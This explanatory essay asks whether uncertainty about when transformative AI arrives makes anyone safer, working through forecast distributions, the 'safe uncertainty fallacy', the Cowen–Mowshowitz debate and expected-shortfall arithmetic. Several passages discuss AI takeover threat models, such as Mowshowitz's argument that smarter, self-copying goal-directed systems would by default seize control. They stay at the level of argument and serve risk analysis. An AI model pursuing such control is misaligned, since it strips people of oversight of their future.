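# Does uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive make anyone safer?

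## What is being asked, and what does "we don't know when" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or to take control if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, puts even odds on AI automating all remote work by 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both men in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, and many other experts' forecasts fall between theirs or outside that range. This disagreement, which spans decades, raises the question of whether everyone else can relax until the experts agree.

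As of December 2026, the question is a practical one. In September OpenAI put forward a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI says that an internal model produced the proof and that its newly released GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and verify it; outside mathematicians had not yet finished examining it. AI is also speeding up its own development. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated this autumn that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027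 if nobody deliberately slows down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). AI has done less well at untidy work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Rob Wiblin describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them and ran the café's bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Forecasters still disagree about how much that weakness will hold AI back.

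### The same word for different events

People disagree about when AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive partly because they define it differently. The term roughly means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, but METR's short briefing *AGI* lists definitions that vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer a scale with five levels, from matching unskilled people to outperforming every skilled one. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly chose a threshold of $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella chose world economic growth of 10%. Someone could consistently expect AI to meet the charter's definition in 2028 and Nadella's in 2045.

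AGI is already here by some of these standards. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that it is. Johnson, writing for their university, reports that they grade the evidence in tiers: adequate conversation, then expert performance across several fields, then revolutionary discoveries. They hold that current models have passed the first two tiers and that few humans would pass the last. In September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also said AGI had arrived, though AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, attributes part of the confusion to there being two separate scales, how general a system is and how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the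 first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people who now say "AGI" mean something high on both scales, which is closer to superintelligence.

The meaning of "transformative AI" has also loosened. The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, chose the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who read this definition picture something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human welfare and power, and the change in them after the Industrial Revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some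 authors do use the term for smaller changes, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Ord keeps the larger sense. His threshold is the point where AI could take over if misaligned, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. He argues that most plans need to produce results before then, because later events are likely to disrupt them.

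The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, uses narrower milestones, some of them tied to choices a company might actually face. They run roughly in order of difficulty:

- An *automated coder* is AI that a leading lab would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast this one.
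- A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is AI that a lab would prefer, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Superintelligence*, in the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

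The early milestones matter to the group because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which speeds up further improvement. On that view, a superhuman researcher could lead to the later milestones soon afterward.

Forecasters may also be predicting different stages of the same development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably changes economies or the balance of power. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the economic change, so a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major effect on jobs until 2045"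 can both be right. In wargames in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

But forecast dates can also differ because of how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would do the same for every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This gap is odd, since an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but this can't fully account for the gap, because the question on occupations included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Most of the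 69-year difference probably comes from how people responded to the wording.

Forecasters disagree about timing even when they use the same definition. In 2023, Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra each estimated the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach different conclusions.

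### Thresholds without sharp edges

Ord uses an analogy to show that a vague threshold can be useful for planning even though no one can say exactly when it is crossed. Hikers see a mountain that rises through the clouds, and talk about what it will be like to stand inside a cloud and then above it. After hours of climbing they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres, and later thins again. At no step can they say that they have just entered the cloud, yet at some point they are plainly in it and later plainly above it. The idea of the cloud still helps them prepare, since they rope themselves together for the stretch with poor visibility and pack cameras for the view.

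In this picture, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Both ideas are most useful from a distance, when people are planning ahead, and least useful at the boundary, where Ord thinks AI is now ("a bit misty", though he sets a higher bar for AGI than Chen and colleagues do). So even afterwards, people may not agree on which year AGI arrived. Arguing over whether today's models count as AGI also does very little to settle whether AI that could take control is two years away or thirty.

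### How to read a timeline

A timeline, in this field, is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. Newspapers usually reduce it to one year, and a good deal goes missing on the way. Suppose a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, spreads the chances like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
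| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 27% |
| 2030 | 9% | 36% |
| 2031 | 8% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 24% (3% a year) | 74% |
| 2041–2060 | 16% (0.8% a year) | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, but the forecaster thinks it 83% likely that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the date with even odds on either side, is the end of 2032. The 80% interval runs from some time in 2028, when the chance of earlier arrival is 10%, to the end of 2060, when it is 90%. An average date does not exist if "never" has any probability.

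The distribution is right-skewed, with a steep rise on the left and a long tail on the right, partly because the milestone cannot arrive before today and has no latest possible date. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project add that computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly in later years, which spreads any delay over more years. The skew also pushes forecasts later as time passes. If 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone and the forecaster in the table learns nothing else, the median moves from the end of 2032 to late 2035.

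Real forecasts look much like this. Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, as reported by Ord, had a mode of 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Eli Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, published with colleagues in August 2026, gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The group has since moved its dates earlier in response to November's evidence. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

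Confusing the mode, or most likely year, with the forecast has already caused trouble. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander had already written at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, and he suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Ord worries that if 2027 passes without incident, the public will dismiss the people who raised the alarm because of a prediction they didn't make.

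"We don't know when" here means that the plausible dates span a wide range, with a real probability on next year. Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his distribution to a clever policymaker, who eventually realizes that Kokotajlo has no idea of the date, which could be anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, or even outside that range. Ord thinks "no idea" understates the information in the distribution but is a far better summary than "four years", which most people would hear as "between three and five".

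### Time to prepare, and three kinds of surprise

We need a few more terms to relate the arrival date to safety. The *arrival time* (T) is the number of years from now until the milestone, and it is uncertain. The *required preparation time* (L) is the number of years of work that adequate safeguards will take. *Lead time* is the time available for that work before arrival. The *safety margin* is T − L, which is negative when preparation is unfinished at arrival.

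These terms help distinguish at least three things people mean by "surprise". One is that AI arrives *earlier than the median forecast*. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all arrivals should do so, but some misses are much larger. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that the factor was about 1.7. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone, himself included, had underestimated progress over eighteen months.

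AI may also arrive *without a recognised warning*, because people can fail to draw the right conclusion in time from evidence they already have. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, "slop". Two months later he was comparing them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin admits that their arrival surprised him and most other people, although a public index that Epoch AI compiles from 40 benchmarks had been climbing two to three times faster since September 2024.

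AI may also arrive *before preparation is finished*, making the safety margin negative. This can happen even with a good forecast or a prominent warning. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and say in the same post that companies are not on track to align one. If they are right on both counts, its arrival will not surprise anyone who read them, but the safeguards will still be missing. If the work were already done, the margin would be positive even if AI arrived ten years before every median forecast.

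## Why does not knowing the date not make us safe?

In the March 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave the name *safe uncertainty fallacy* to an argument he kept meeting in debates about AI, that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will turn out fine. Few people would say this outright. More often, someone points out that experts disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, and listeners feel reassured.

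The argument against relaxing runs as follows:

1. People will probably be able to build transformative AI at some point.
2. Nobody knows when. The plausible dates include the next few years, with a probability too large to ignore.
3. Adequate safeguards need years of work, and that work is unfinished.
4. So AI may arrive before the safeguards are ready.
5. If it does, the harm could be enormous and permanent, and nobody has good grounds for being confident that it won't be.
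6. A real chance of enormous, permanent harm justifies spending something now to reduce it.
7. So people should be preparing now, even though they don't know the date.

The unknown date matters only at step 2, because without knowing it no one can rule out an early arrival. The argument doesn't require an early arrival to be likely. Ord's 10% chance of arrival within three years would be enough. For many people, even a 1% chance within five years would be enough if everyone's life were at stake.

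A critic who thinks that present methods lack an essential ingredient, such as the ability to go on learning from experience, may put the chance of transformative AI in the next decade far below 1% and reject step 2. Another may reject step 6 because they think no useful safety work is possible until the technology exists, so spending money on it now achieves nothing. Both objections deserve an answer, but neither relies on our not knowing when transformative AI will arrive, and the first critic claims to know quite a lot about the timing.

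Not knowing when transformative AI will arrive doesn't by itself show that it will come late, that there is no reason to act yet, or that things will go well. People who take comfort from not knowing usually draw one of these conclusions.

### "We don't know when, so it will be late"

Alexander says that people applied the fallacy to AI timelines for years, saying that nobody could know when AGI would come but behaving as though it were decades away. Then GPT-4 appeared, and he thinks it "sort of" qualified as what most people had expected to take decades. Many people would dispute that description of GPT-4, but his logical point doesn't depend on it. If you have no idea when something will happen, you can't rule out that it will happen soon.

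If we rolled a twenty-sided die once a year and AI arrived the first time it showed a 1, the average wait would be 20 years. But there would be a 23% chance of a 1 within the first five rolls, and a 13% chance of still waiting after forty. Earlier rolls don't affect later ones, so the average remaining wait would stay at 20 years until a 1 came up. Someone who watched only the die would give the same uncertain forecast of about twenty years every year, even just before AI arrived. AI researchers have more to go on than this, and the example shows only that a long expected wait is compatible with an early arrival, and that an unchanging forecast is no evidence that the event is still far off.

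To conclude that we are safe because we don't know the date, we must also assume that early dates are improbable. People often base that assumption on how hard the problem looks to them, which is a poor guide. Hardly anyone alive knew more about flight than Wilbur Wright when he told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903. Not seeing how to do something can feel much the same two years before success as fifty years before. However, the story is famous because Wright was so wrong, and other people have said "fifty years" and been right, so it shows at most that experts sometimes badly misjudge how far off success is.

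A better argument for a late date starts from the fact that every decade so far has passed without transformative AI. One might therefore give any particular decade a very low probability and demand strong evidence before raising it. This supplies the missing premise, but it would suit a decade drawn at random, and in this one some of the world's richest companies are trying to build the technology and, by METR's estimate, AI is already speeding up the work. A sceptic can fairly answer that fast progress doesn't tell us how much is left to do. But the sceptic is then defending a forecast that puts most of the probability on late dates, which may be right but needs evidence to support it.

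### "We don't know when, so there is no reason to act yet"

Waiting for better information about AI makes sense only if the information comes early enough to use. Some people accept that AI might come soon, but think nobody can justify spending money or passing laws without knowing the date. This assumes that waiting does little harm. Cities near geological faults require stronger buildings, although no seismologist can tell them the date of the next earthquake. They could safely wait for a date only if it came with enough time to rebuild the city. According to the "fire alarm" argument, no agreed signal about AI will come early enough to use.

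This inference also appears in policy debates. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes opponents of regulation arguing that because AI's future is uncertain, governments should not try to regulate it comprehensively. He grants that this would be a good objection to rules about particular uses of AI, since nobody knows what the uses will be. But he says the people worried about catastrophe mostly don't want such rules and instead want protection against the uncertainty itself.

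Mowshowitz seems right that uncertainty counts against some measures much more than others. A law written around one product, or around an arrival date of 2030, may be useless if the forecast behind it is wrong. Work on controlling powerful AI is of some use whether the technology comes in three years or thirty. So not knowing the date is a reason to prefer some measures over others, but not a general reason to take none.

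Uncertainty about the date also doesn't justify every drastic measure that someone proposes. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner compares the AI debate to the covid debate, in which one loud camp wanted permanent lockdown and another wanted to let the virus spread. He thinks both positions were untenable, as are shutting down AI entirely and simply pressing ahead. Instead, he proposes a crash programme of research on preventing misalignment, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that accelerated covid vaccines. More money may not speed up alignment research as it did vaccine production, but his proposal shows that there are options between doing nothing and stopping everything.

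A critic might argue that safety work is impossible before the technology exists. If that were true, it would justify waiting even if everyone knew that AI would arrive in 2035, so the argument does not depend on uncertainty about the date.

### "We don't know what will happen, so it will go well"

In 2023, Alexander criticized *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution. The post is more about what AI will do than when it will arrive, and it contains the most serious case for staying calm about uncertainty.

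Cowen observes that most Americans alive today have never lived through radical technological change, and he thinks AI is about to end that. He writes that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would keep it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, by which he means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including those in which humanity is destroyed. He also suspects that people who worry about AI are biased, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a complicated society might adapt. He thinks this makes people gloomier the longer they reason about an open future.

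Cowen mocks nine-part arguments for doom built on eight new concepts, and simple arithmetic helps his case. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all nine are right is only 13%. People who find each step plausible can easily end up far too confident in the conclusion.

The history of failed prophecies also seems to favour Cowen. His post does not use this argument, but it comes up in the wider debate. *doom force that gives life meaning* (2023), a post on Matt Ball's blog, recommends Cowen's interview on the podcast EconTalk for its discussion of apocalyptic thinking through history. It first quotes a famous forecast from the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book on overpopulation, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines on that scale did not happen. Many other predicted catastrophes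 never happened either, and someone who believed every prediction of catastrophe would have been wrong nearly every time.

This record of failed predictions is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the harm, but it is harder to say by how much. Nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of past predictions of it could contain only failures. Some other disasters didn't happen because people worked to prevent them, and a list of failed predictions doesn't distinguish these from false alarms. For example, high-yielding wheat and rice were part of the reason Ehrlich was wrong.

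But even if the record is as reassuring as it looks, it has no bearing on the date. Suppose the imaginary forecaster of the previous section, who put a 44% chance on arrival by the end of 2031, also thinks AI would have a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrived. The chance of an arrival by 2031 that leads to catastrophe is then about 15%. If the forecaster lowers the one-in-three estimate to 3% because of the failed prophecies, the combined chance drops to 1.3%, but the chance of arrival by 2031 is still 44%.

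Cowen is calm about the danger even though he expects the upheaval "probably pretty soon". The Cato Institute's *AI must we act now* lists him among the signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

Alexander tries three versions of the argument that this agnosticism at least justifies a low probability of harm, but admits he has trouble finding the strong one.

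One argument for safety is that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume the risk is very low. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. No starship has ever killed us, but only because none has ever come, so the lack of a record is not very comforting. The base rate also depends on which class of events one picks. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have killed humanity zero times, but Alexander says that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times and wiped them out every time. His prehistory is shaky, since some of these species lived side by side for long periods and nobody is sure why most of them vanished, but it works well enough as a warning. Anyone who relies on a base rate has to argue for their choice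 of comparison, including Cowen when he uses the printing press.

Another version of the argument relies on counting scenarios. If a hundred things could happen and human extinction is one of them, its chance is 1% only if all hundred are equally likely, and there is no reason they should be. Alexander points out that one could push the figure below 0.5% just by thinking up more stories about friendly aliens. Cowen's remark that "all the possibilities are distant" has the same weakness. Any single detailed future is improbable, but one of them will happen, so the risk depends on the combined probability of the bad ones.

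Mowshowitz makes the same point in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, where he argues that the danger doesn't depend on a particular story. If people build systems that are more intelligent than humans, run faster and can copy themselves, and give them goals, he thinks those systems will by default take control of the future, and that most of the ways this could happen are bad for us. This answers the arithmetic about nine-part arguments, because an outcome can be likely when many separate routes lead to it, even if each route is unlikely. The real disagreement is over whether so many routes do lead there, and Mowshowitz argues that they do at far greater length than Cowen argues against it.

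The last version is a rule that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors reported no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had done the studies yet, but many people took the statement as reassurance.

Cowen's demand is more moderate. According to the episode description he reprints in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. He challenged them on the programme to produce an "actual mathematical model", according to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. In a comment that Cowen published in Marginal Revolution (2023), Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that the field had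 written too few formal papers but doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought that most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority.

How likely the harm is doesn't depend on who has the burden of proof, though it is reasonable to ask for a strong case before governments restrict people's freedom. One Astral Codex Ten reader uses the term "null hypothesis football" for arguments in which each side declares its own view the default and assumes either no risk or a large one until the other side proves otherwise.

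A reassuring argument is stronger when it offers evidence. In the blog post *AI risks* (2023), Further or Alternatively observes that computers have become enormously better at human-like tasks without showing any sign of resisting the people who use them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to talk as though it had feelings, Microsoft stopped it. Observations like these can support a low estimate of harm, but they can go out of date, so anyone who relied on them in 2023 has to keep checking how newer systems behave.

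The rest of Cowen's case doesn't depend on predicting anything. He expects to be asked whether you would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the calm period is ending whatever anyone does, China will build AI if America doesn't, and international agreement is out of reach, so we may as well get the benefits. The Free Press, which republished the post as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), introduced it as an argument that nobody can or will stop this technology. Mowshowitz replies that he wouldn't board, and that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety.

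Cowen and Mowshowitz are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. They disagree about how large the danger is and whether slowing down is possible or wise, but Cowen says he supports alignment work and has funded some of it. If he is right that transformative AI is unavoidable, making it safe becomes more important, because it could still end in disaster.

### Unknown does not mean soon, or doomed

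It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat uncertainty as a reason to be confident of disaster. A reader of Mowshowitz's reply remarks that if we really were radically uncertain about AI's safety, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Someone who is 95% sure of disaster needs to justify that confidence as much as someone who is 95% sure of a good outcome.

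Alexander makes a small mistake when he says that if you have total uncertainty about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. That rule fails for dates. Suppose you know nothing about when AI will arrive. By the rule, there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2030 and also a 50% chance that it arrives by 2035. Both can be true only if there is no chance of its arriving between 2030 and 2035, and knowing nothing gives you no grounds for ruling those years out. As with counting scenarios, the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities.

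Some of Mowshowitz's reply has this flaw too. He suggests that under true agnosticism we should consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and notice that few contain anything we value. But engineers don't pick minds at random from all the possible ones. His argument that more capable systems tend to take control from less capable ones is much stronger, because it describes a cause and we can test its steps.

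A sceptical Astral Codex Ten reader parodies this style of reasoning. The reader suggests that a fleet of Vogons, the aliens who demolish the Earth in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might be on its way, and that superhuman AI might be our only hope of stopping it. There is no evidence for or against this, so the reader asks whether we are willing to take the chance. The parody works against anyone who argues from bare possibility. It is weaker against the seven steps above, because there is evidence for step 2. Companies are spending enormous sums on building more capable AI, and people can measure their progress.

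Excitement about a technology can also come far too early. By 1843, Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer and Ada Lovelace had published a program for it. She saw that such a machine might one day do much more than arithmetic, though she warned readers against exaggerating its powers. Nobody completed an electronic machine that general for another hundred years. Since nobody in 1843 knew the date, it was reasonable to think the machine might arrive soon, but counting on it would have been a mistake. People who expect transformative AI in the next few years need positive evidence, such as the measured speed-up in AI research, just as people who expect it in 2080 do.

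### What engineers mean by a margin

An unknown date doesn't tell us whether AI is close or far off, but we still have to decide how to respond to it. Engineers have long dealt with unknown loads by using a "safety margin", a term that comes from their work. It means spare capacity beyond the load a structure is expected to carry, and engineers make it larger when they are less sure of the load.

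Suppose the heaviest load on a bridge each year follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. A bridge that can hold 131 tonnes will be overloaded about once in a thousand years. Now suppose the engineer is less sure about the traffic, and the standard deviation is 30 tonnes. To be equally safe, the bridge has to hold 193 tonnes. If the builders leave it at 131, the chance of an overload in any year rises from 0.1% to about 15%, even though the average load is the same. The uncertainty is a reason to pay for another 62 tonnes of strength, but the bridge is no safer unless the builders add it.

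Preparation for AI works the same way, except that the safety margin (T − L) is spare time rather than spare strength. People can create that margin by finishing work early or slowing AI down, but being unable to name a date doesn't create any. Engineers can calculate how big a bridge's margin should be because they have records of traffic on thousands of bridges. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so anyone who puts a precise figure on the chance of being caught unprepared is relying on judgement, including judgement about the shape of the curve.

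The word "conservative" causes a related confusion. Someone planning a town's water supply makes the conservative assumption that the river will run low. Someone designing a spillway, the channel that lets floodwater escape a dam, makes the conservative assumption that the same river will run very high. They may agree completely about the river and still make different assumptions, because one would suffer from too little water and the other from too much.

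Forecasters who want to avoid hype call a late date for transformative AI conservative. A researcher who predicts 2050 is unlikely to be ridiculed, and an investor who assumes that profits will come late is less likely to lose money. But for someone planning safeguards, the conservative assumption is an early date. Suppose a government relies on a cautious forecast of 2045 and schedules its safeguards for completion in 2044. If AI arrives in 2032, the forecaster will be embarrassed, but the government will still be twelve years from finishing its safeguards.

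Planning for an early date has drawbacks too. Hurried work may fit the wrong kind of AI, and restrictions can delay useful medicines along with dangerous systems. Officials who announce an early date also risk the loss of trust that Ord fears if 2027 passes uneventfully. They can reduce that risk by keeping the planning date separate from the forecast. A planner can think that transformative AI will most likely arrive in the late 2030s and still want certain safeguards working by 2029, just as the designer of the spillway prepares for the great flood without expecting it this winter.

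## How does uncertainty about the date differ from time to prepare?

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers knew exactly when this fault, known as Y2K, would occur, and they had years to find, repair and test the affected programs. Suppose engineers learn of another fault that will occur in exactly three years but take five years to repair. They know the date as precisely as the Y2K programmers did, but they will finish two years late.

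Knowing the date therefore can't be what made Y2K manageable. Unknown dates can also go either way:

| | Enough time | Too little time |
|---|---|---|
| Date known | Y2K: an exact date, with years of notice | Exactly 3 years away, with 5 years of work to do |
| Date unknown | Some time between 20 and 60 years away, with 5 years of work to do | Some time in the next 4 years, with 5 years of work to do |

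Suppose preparation takes more than four years but less than 20, and people start at once. If the event is 20 to 60 years away, they know they will finish in time, and if it will happen within the next four years, they know they won't. People in the first case are far less sure of the date but far safer. Their safety depends on whether the plausible dates fall before or after the work is finished, which the width of the range doesn't determine.

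Knowing the date helps. Engineers who know they have three years for a five-year job can hire more people, drop the less urgent repairs or switch off the most dangerous machines before the deadline. But unless they make changes like these, the job still takes five years.

Transformative AI doesn't fit neatly into any of the four boxes, because its plausible arrival dates run from next year to the second half of the century, and the work on safeguards could finish within that range. So we need to ask how likely the work is to finish after transformative AI arrives, and how long after.

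### How likely, and how late

Preparation is late when the time until AI arrives, T, is shorter than the required preparation time, L. The probability of this is P(T < L). The *shortfall* is the number of years of work still undone when AI arrives. It equals L − T if AI comes first and zero otherwise, or max(0, L − T). The *expected shortfall*, E[max(0, L − T)], is the average shortfall over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability.

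The imaginary forecaster from the first section gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2032. If the safeguards will be ready on that day, six years from now, the chance that they will be late is 50%. The expected shortfall is the sum of what each of the six years adds on average. A year counts in full if AI has arrived before it begins, and not at all if AI still hasn't arrived when it ends, so on average it adds the average probability during that year that AI is already here. During 2027 that probability climbs from 0 to 5%, so the year adds about 0.025 years. The next five years add 0.11, 0.22, 0.315, 0.40 and 0.47, for a total of about 1.5 years. In general, the expected shortfall is the area under the curve of P(T < t) from t = 0 to t = L.

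We can isolate the effect of uncertainty by keeping the median arrival time at ten years and changing only the spread. A *lognormal* distribution is convenient because it keeps the arrival time, T, from being negative and has a long right tail, as real forecasts do. The logarithm of T follows a bell curve, and the log-spread, σ, is the standard deviation of that curve. With σ = 0.3, the 80% interval runs from 6.8 to 14.7 years, which would be an unusually confident forecast. With σ = 1.0, it runs from 2.8 to 36 years. Toby Ord's interval, 3 to 100 years, is wider than either.

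Suppose the safeguards need five years. The natural logarithm of 5 is 0.693 below that of 10, which is the middle of the bell curve. With the narrow spread, that difference is 0.693/0.3 = 2.31 standard deviations, and 1% of the curve lies below five years. With the wide spread, it is 0.69 standard deviations, and 24% of the curve lies below five years.

The expected shortfall also has an exact formula. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, let d = ln(L/10)/σ, and let m be the mean arrival time, which is 10 × exp(σ²/2). Then:

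- P(T < L) = Φ(d)
- E[max(0, L − T)] = L × Φ(d) − m × Φ(d − σ)

For five years of work and the wide spread, this gives 5 × 0.2441 − 16.49 × 0.0452, or about 0.475 years. Here are the results for a five-year job and a fifteen-year job:

| Work needed (L) | Log-spread (σ) | Chance of being late | Expected shortfall | Average lateness, if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.3 | 1% | 0.005 years | 0.5 years |
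| 5 years | 1.0 | 24% | 0.475 years | 1.9 years |
| 15 years | 0.3 | 91% | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 15 years | 1.0 | 66% | 5.3 years | 8.1 years |

People with five years of work to do are worse off on every measure when the date becomes less certain. Their expected shortfall rises from about two days to nearly six months.

For the fifteen-year job, widening the curve lowers the chance of being late from 91% to 66%. Half the probability lies on each side of ten years however wide the curve is. Widening it moves probability out of the middle, which brings the chance of being late closer to 50%, whether it started above or below. A wider spread therefore lowers the chance of being late only for people who would probably have been late.

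That raises their chance of finishing in time from 9% to 34%. But early dates have also become more likely, and when they finish late, they are late by an average of eight years instead of five.

The average safety margin on the fifteen-year job is −4.5 years with the narrow spread and +1.5 years with the wide spread, because the mean arrival time rises from 10.5 to 16.5 years. A planner who looked only at the wide spread's average would conclude that there was time to spare, although the work would still be late in two cases out of three. If AI arrives in four years, nobody can use the extra time that a forty-year arrival would have allowed.

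The most important column of the table depends on how the harm works. If unfinished safeguards are useless, then being a month late is as bad as being ten years late, and we should look at the chance of being late. In that case, uncertainty helps people who are far behind. If each missing year adds about the same amount of harm, we should look at the expected shortfall. Both assumptions may well be too simple, since some safeguards would be useful long before the full set was ready.

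### Jensen's inequality

The expected shortfall rose in both examples because an early arrival adds more to the shortfall than a late arrival removes. If the work takes ten years and AI will certainly arrive in ten, the shortfall is zero. If AI will instead arrive in either five years or fifteen, with even odds, the average is still ten years, but the shortfall is five years in the first case and zero in the second, so the expected shortfall is 2.5 years. The five extra years in the second case don't offset the shortfall in the first, because a shortfall can't go below zero.

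This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. It concerns *convex* functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For such a function f, the average of f(T) is at least as large as f of the average T. If we plot the shortfall against the arrival date, the line slopes down until the work is finished and then runs flat along zero, which is a convex shape. Therefore:

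E[max(0, L − T)] ≥ max(0, L − E[T])

We can compare a less certain date with a more certain one by replacing each possible date with a gamble that has the same average. For example, a forecaster who had put 30% on 2035 might become less sure and put 15% on 2033 and 15% on 2037 instead. By Jensen's inequality, the gamble's expected shortfall is at least as large as the shortfall in 2035 was. This holds for every date the forecaster spreads out, so the total expected shortfall can't fall. It may stay the same, because if the safeguards will be ready in 2030, it makes no difference whether AI arrives in 2033, 2035 or 2037.

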